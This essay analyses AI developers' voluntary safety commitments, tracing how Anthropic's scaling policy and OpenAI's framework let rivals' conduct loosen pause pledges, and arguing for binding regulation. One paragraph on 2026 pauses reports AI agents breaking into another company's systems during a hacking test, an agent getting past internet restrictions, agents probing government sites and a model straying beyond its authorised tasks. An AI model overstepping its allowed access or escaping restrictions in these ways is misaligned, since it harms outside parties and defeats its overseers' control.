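Anthropic's 2023 policy contained an escape clause for extreme emergencies. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help stop it, the company might loosen its restrictions substantially. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. The clause comes close to meeting the conditions for an emergency exemption, but it required the company only to consult governments,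 not to get their permission, and it had no end date.

The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under a footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

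These two clauses have different justifications. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to be free to prevent a catastrophe, while the later clause would have released it because someone else had already made a catastrophe more likely. The plant owner would be using the later justification if she asked to run without containment because a factory across the river had started doing so and the town was no longer safe anyway.

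OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
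3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The fourth condition may require very little, because a company can easily be more careful than a rival that takes no precautions. The second is the main constraint, but its weakness is that each developer would apply it separately. If five companies each decide that one more percentage point of risk is not meaningful, together they add about five points. OpenAI also makes the judgement itself, so the public acknowledgement is the only condition that outsiders can easily check. Like both of Anthropic's clauses, OpenAI's has no provision for restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves.

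### The change of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which drops the promise to pause regardless of what others do. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

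Anthropic gave three further reasons in the announcement. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. For example, the research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers and concluded that it was "currently not possible".

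The first of these reasons, uncertainty about a threshold, made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it didn't prevent Anthropic from acting itself. The company had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The third reason is stronger, since a developer that promises to wait for an impossible safeguard has promised to stop indefinitely. But anyone who pledges to hold back unless a protection is in place accepts that the protection may not be available.

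The competitor clause in the second version already covered much of what Anthropic feared. If a reckless rival had passed a dangerous threshold, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards without rewriting the policy. The clause didn't cover a case in which Anthropic reached a threshold first, couldn't build the required safeguards and had careful rivals close behind. In that case, the old policy would have required Anthropic to wait, perhaps losing its lead. The new policy removes that requirement in advance, based on a forecast of what competitors will do.

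In exchange, Anthropic took on duties to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can therefore learn more than before about a decision to go ahead, but Anthropic no longer has to reach a fixed level of safety first.

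### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in certain circumstances, which are listed in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, in effect since 8 July. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

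Third, Anthropic promises that if a competitor has clearly done better on a single precaution, and Anthropic could do the same at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

The table compares the old and new policies for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
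| Anthropic is far ahead | Hold back | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Hold back | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safety measures | Hold back, or lower the safeguards and acknowledge the risk | No promise to delay |
| Nobody knows how careful the rivals are | Hold back | No promise to delay |

The last two situations are the most likely, because leads are short and companies know little about one another's precautions. Even if each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of having strong measures, the chance that all four had them would be only 41%. One company without them is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which applied only if every rival did the same. The post calls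 it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will never slow down.

#### When a model counts as highly capable

The first two promises apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic will treat a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress has reached, or probably will reach, twice the speed of the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July the company added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools.

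In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. WPXI reported the estimate in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding seems to closely match the policy's second test, but METR looked at one company and one kind of task, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. The old thresholds had the same uncertainty, and Anthropic still resolves it.

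#### Pausing in other cases

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, stated explicitly that the company may also pause when none of the listed situations applies. Under the current wording, it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications, and this one does little more than state an intention, which lasts only as long as the reasons for it. Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

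The policy also contains some checks on the company's leaders. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, the chief executive needs the agreement of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The company must also report what it knows about competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy itself. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so people who rely on the old version may get no warning.

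### Why the change was a revision

Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with different pledges and did not promise to restore it, so the change was a revision rather than a suspension. The full recommendations for the industry still exist, and the company hopes to follow them if others do. But it gave no date or test for restoring the old pledge, and could leave it out permanently without breaking the new policy.

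Because the revision has no end date, nobody has to check whether Anthropic resumes the old commitment on time. Anthropic also made the change before reaching the levels at which the old promise was likely to be hardest to keep. Openly revising a promise is better than secretly breaking it, but an owner who withdrew her pledge a week before she expected the shell to fail would have given her neighbours the same bad news as one who suspended it a week later.

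Anthropic's main stated reason for not pausing alone is that doing so could leave the world in more danger, which would be a reason to go ahead even if AI had no benefits. The company also considers future benefits. It counts the loss of its ability to serve the public among the downsides of pausing, and its Risk Reports must weigh benefits against risks. The first reason requires evidence of what rivals would do in Anthropic's absence, while the second requires evidence of how much good would be lost or delayed, which is the kind of question Bostrom's timing model addresses.

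### A promise or a plan

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the change, arguing that the pledge to pause had distorted the company's incentives and that the policy had always been open to revision. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral judge, but the distortion he describes is plausible. A company that must stop whenever it lacks a certain safeguard has a reason to define the safeguard loosely, or to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

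That is a serious objection to letting a company judge whether it has kept its own promise, but a weaker one to the promise itself, because the company could have let somebody else define the safeguards and judge the tests. Dropping the pledge also leaves the incentive in place. Anthropic now has a reason to conclude that it has no significant lead, or that some competitor is careless, since either conclusion allows it to continue.

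Critics answered that people had relied on the pledge as a promise. GovAI notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers who believed that the leading companies would stop voluntarily had less reason to require it. Employees may have relied on the pledge too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He doesn't say how many joined because of the pledge to pause, but a company that uses its good practices to recruit people owes them more than a notice when it drops one.

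Anthropic can point out that it always called the policy a living document, but a reader could reasonably take that to cover the details and not the central promise. Anthropic drew the same distinction in October 2024, when it described the second version of the policy as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment still appeared at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), nine months before the company dropped it.

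A commitment can affect a developer's behavior even if the developer can change it at will, though some critics argue that such a commitment commits it to nothing. Anthropic says that its old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also lost some trust by changing the policy, and a board vote in public view is more of an obstacle to change than a private decision. Even nonbinding goals can have results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards in October 2026, almost three months before its target date.

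But Anthropic could achieve all these successes while continuing to build models. It says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it gave up its pause commitment before keeping it became very expensive. Its record therefore shows that a voluntary policy can make a company work harder on safety, but not whether such a policy would make a company stop building models.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

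The comparative argument for the new policy is of a type that the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says someone else will do it if he refuses. Governments have defended arms sales in the same way.

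Glover separated this from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he answered with a story. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit eats one villager's lunch, each has harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, he can say that no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could detect that share alone.

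His reply applies directly to a developer that calls its added risk small. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one company stops, the risk falls to about 7.8%, so that company was adding 1.8 percentage points, nearly the 2 points it would add if it were the only one. The other companies only slightly reduce the risk it adds, even though they make that risk look small beside the total.

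The claim that someone else would do the same thing is sometimes true, so it needs a different answer. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without safeguards, so a second one of the same quality may add little danger. The outcome might also depend mostly on who builds the most powerful system first. If a careful company would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 5%, and the careless one would win if the other paused, pausing would raise the risk by three percentage points. Anthropic's argument is strongest in cases like this, but the company has to show that it is more careful than its rival, that the rival wouldn't slow down too, and that its own progress doesn't make the rival hurry.

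Glover thought that a person who judges actions by their results must also count side effects, including how one person's conduct affects what others do. This matters a great deal when several companies each argue that they must go ahead because the others will, since each company that goes ahead gives the others that reason. The argument may be sound for each company even if none of them wants the resulting situation.

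The argument that a competitor would build the same system at the same time anyway weakens any appeal to future benefits, because the competitor would deliver the cures as well as the dangers. A developer that uses this argument to say its restraint would prevent no harm can't also count every patient its models might save as a reason to continue. It can count only the harms and benefits that would differ if the competitor built the system instead.

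### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers sometimes hold back unilaterally, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In late September, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past internet restrictions a few days earlier, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters.

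These were real sacrifices for a company in a close race. But OpenAI acted only after its systems had already attacked somebody, and it alone would decide when it was confident enough to resume. It deserves some credit for pausing after the attack, though less than a developer that stays paused because a safeguard is broken.

Amodei called for more in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks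 both companies have already fallen short of this promise, because they let evaluators in but withhold some access to protect their intellectual property.

#### The delay until January

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough. The company had also moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

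Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model quickly helps build a better one. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

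Critics responded in the first days of December. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait that Anthropic chose for itself absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks, compared with one to one and a half years under the proposed law.

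Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches still believes that a delay took place, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month. The prospectus is the best outside evidence for this voluntary measure, since companies can face legal penalties for lying to investors in a prospectus.

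The delay is also evidence against a broad reading of the February argument, since Anthropic evidently doesn't believe that every pause by a single developer makes the world less safe. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could have used up a large part of a lead, yet Anthropic judged that waiting alone was worthwhile. Investors didn't seem alarmed: the shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. This doesn't refute the argument about long pauses, since a company that can withstand a delay of six weeks may not be able to withstand one of two years.

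Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is also an if-then commitment, but its condition is the company's own belief, and the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose by doing so.

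### What a binding rule would add

In 2026, two leading companies gave up time they could have used to get ahead, so the year's record doesn't support the view that voluntary restraint is worthless. But the known pauses lasted only weeks, and nobody outside the companies could prolong them. Anthropic changed its policy when it faced the prospect of a much longer wait.

Its stated reason for doing so is also the best argument for a rule that covers every developer. A company that fears losing ground to careless rivals would not have that fear if the rivals had to pause too. Anthropic makes this point in its policy, writing that its industry recommendations would best take effect through third parties with authority over all the relevant developers. Amodei likewise writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants regulators to be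 able to block the training or release of a model, and he compares this to the rules for aircraft and medicines.

Conditional promises can't replace a law. If every company promises to be careful as long as all the others are, they keep their promises whether they are all careful or all careless, and nothing in the promises makes care the more likely outcome. A law requires all of them to be careful, and its penalties deter any company that would rather race while the others wait.

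However, a law would have some of the same problems that defeated the voluntary pledge. Amodei would have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't propose figures for those thresholds, and Anthropic's experience suggests that an agency would struggle to tell when a model had passed one. Unlike a developer, the agency would not profit from deciding that a model was below the threshold, but it might be too cautious and keep useful systems from people who need them.

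National law also doesn't bind foreign developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei puts the lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases and hopes to protect it by restricting chip exports. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American developers under a binding national rule could still use foreign rivals as an excuse, though no longer domestic ones.

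A fixed waiting period is probably the easiest rule to start with, because an inspector can count 60 days much more reliably than she can judge whether a model could replace a research department. She would still have to know when training ended and what the company used the model for afterwards, which would require the full access that the companies have so far been reluctant to give.
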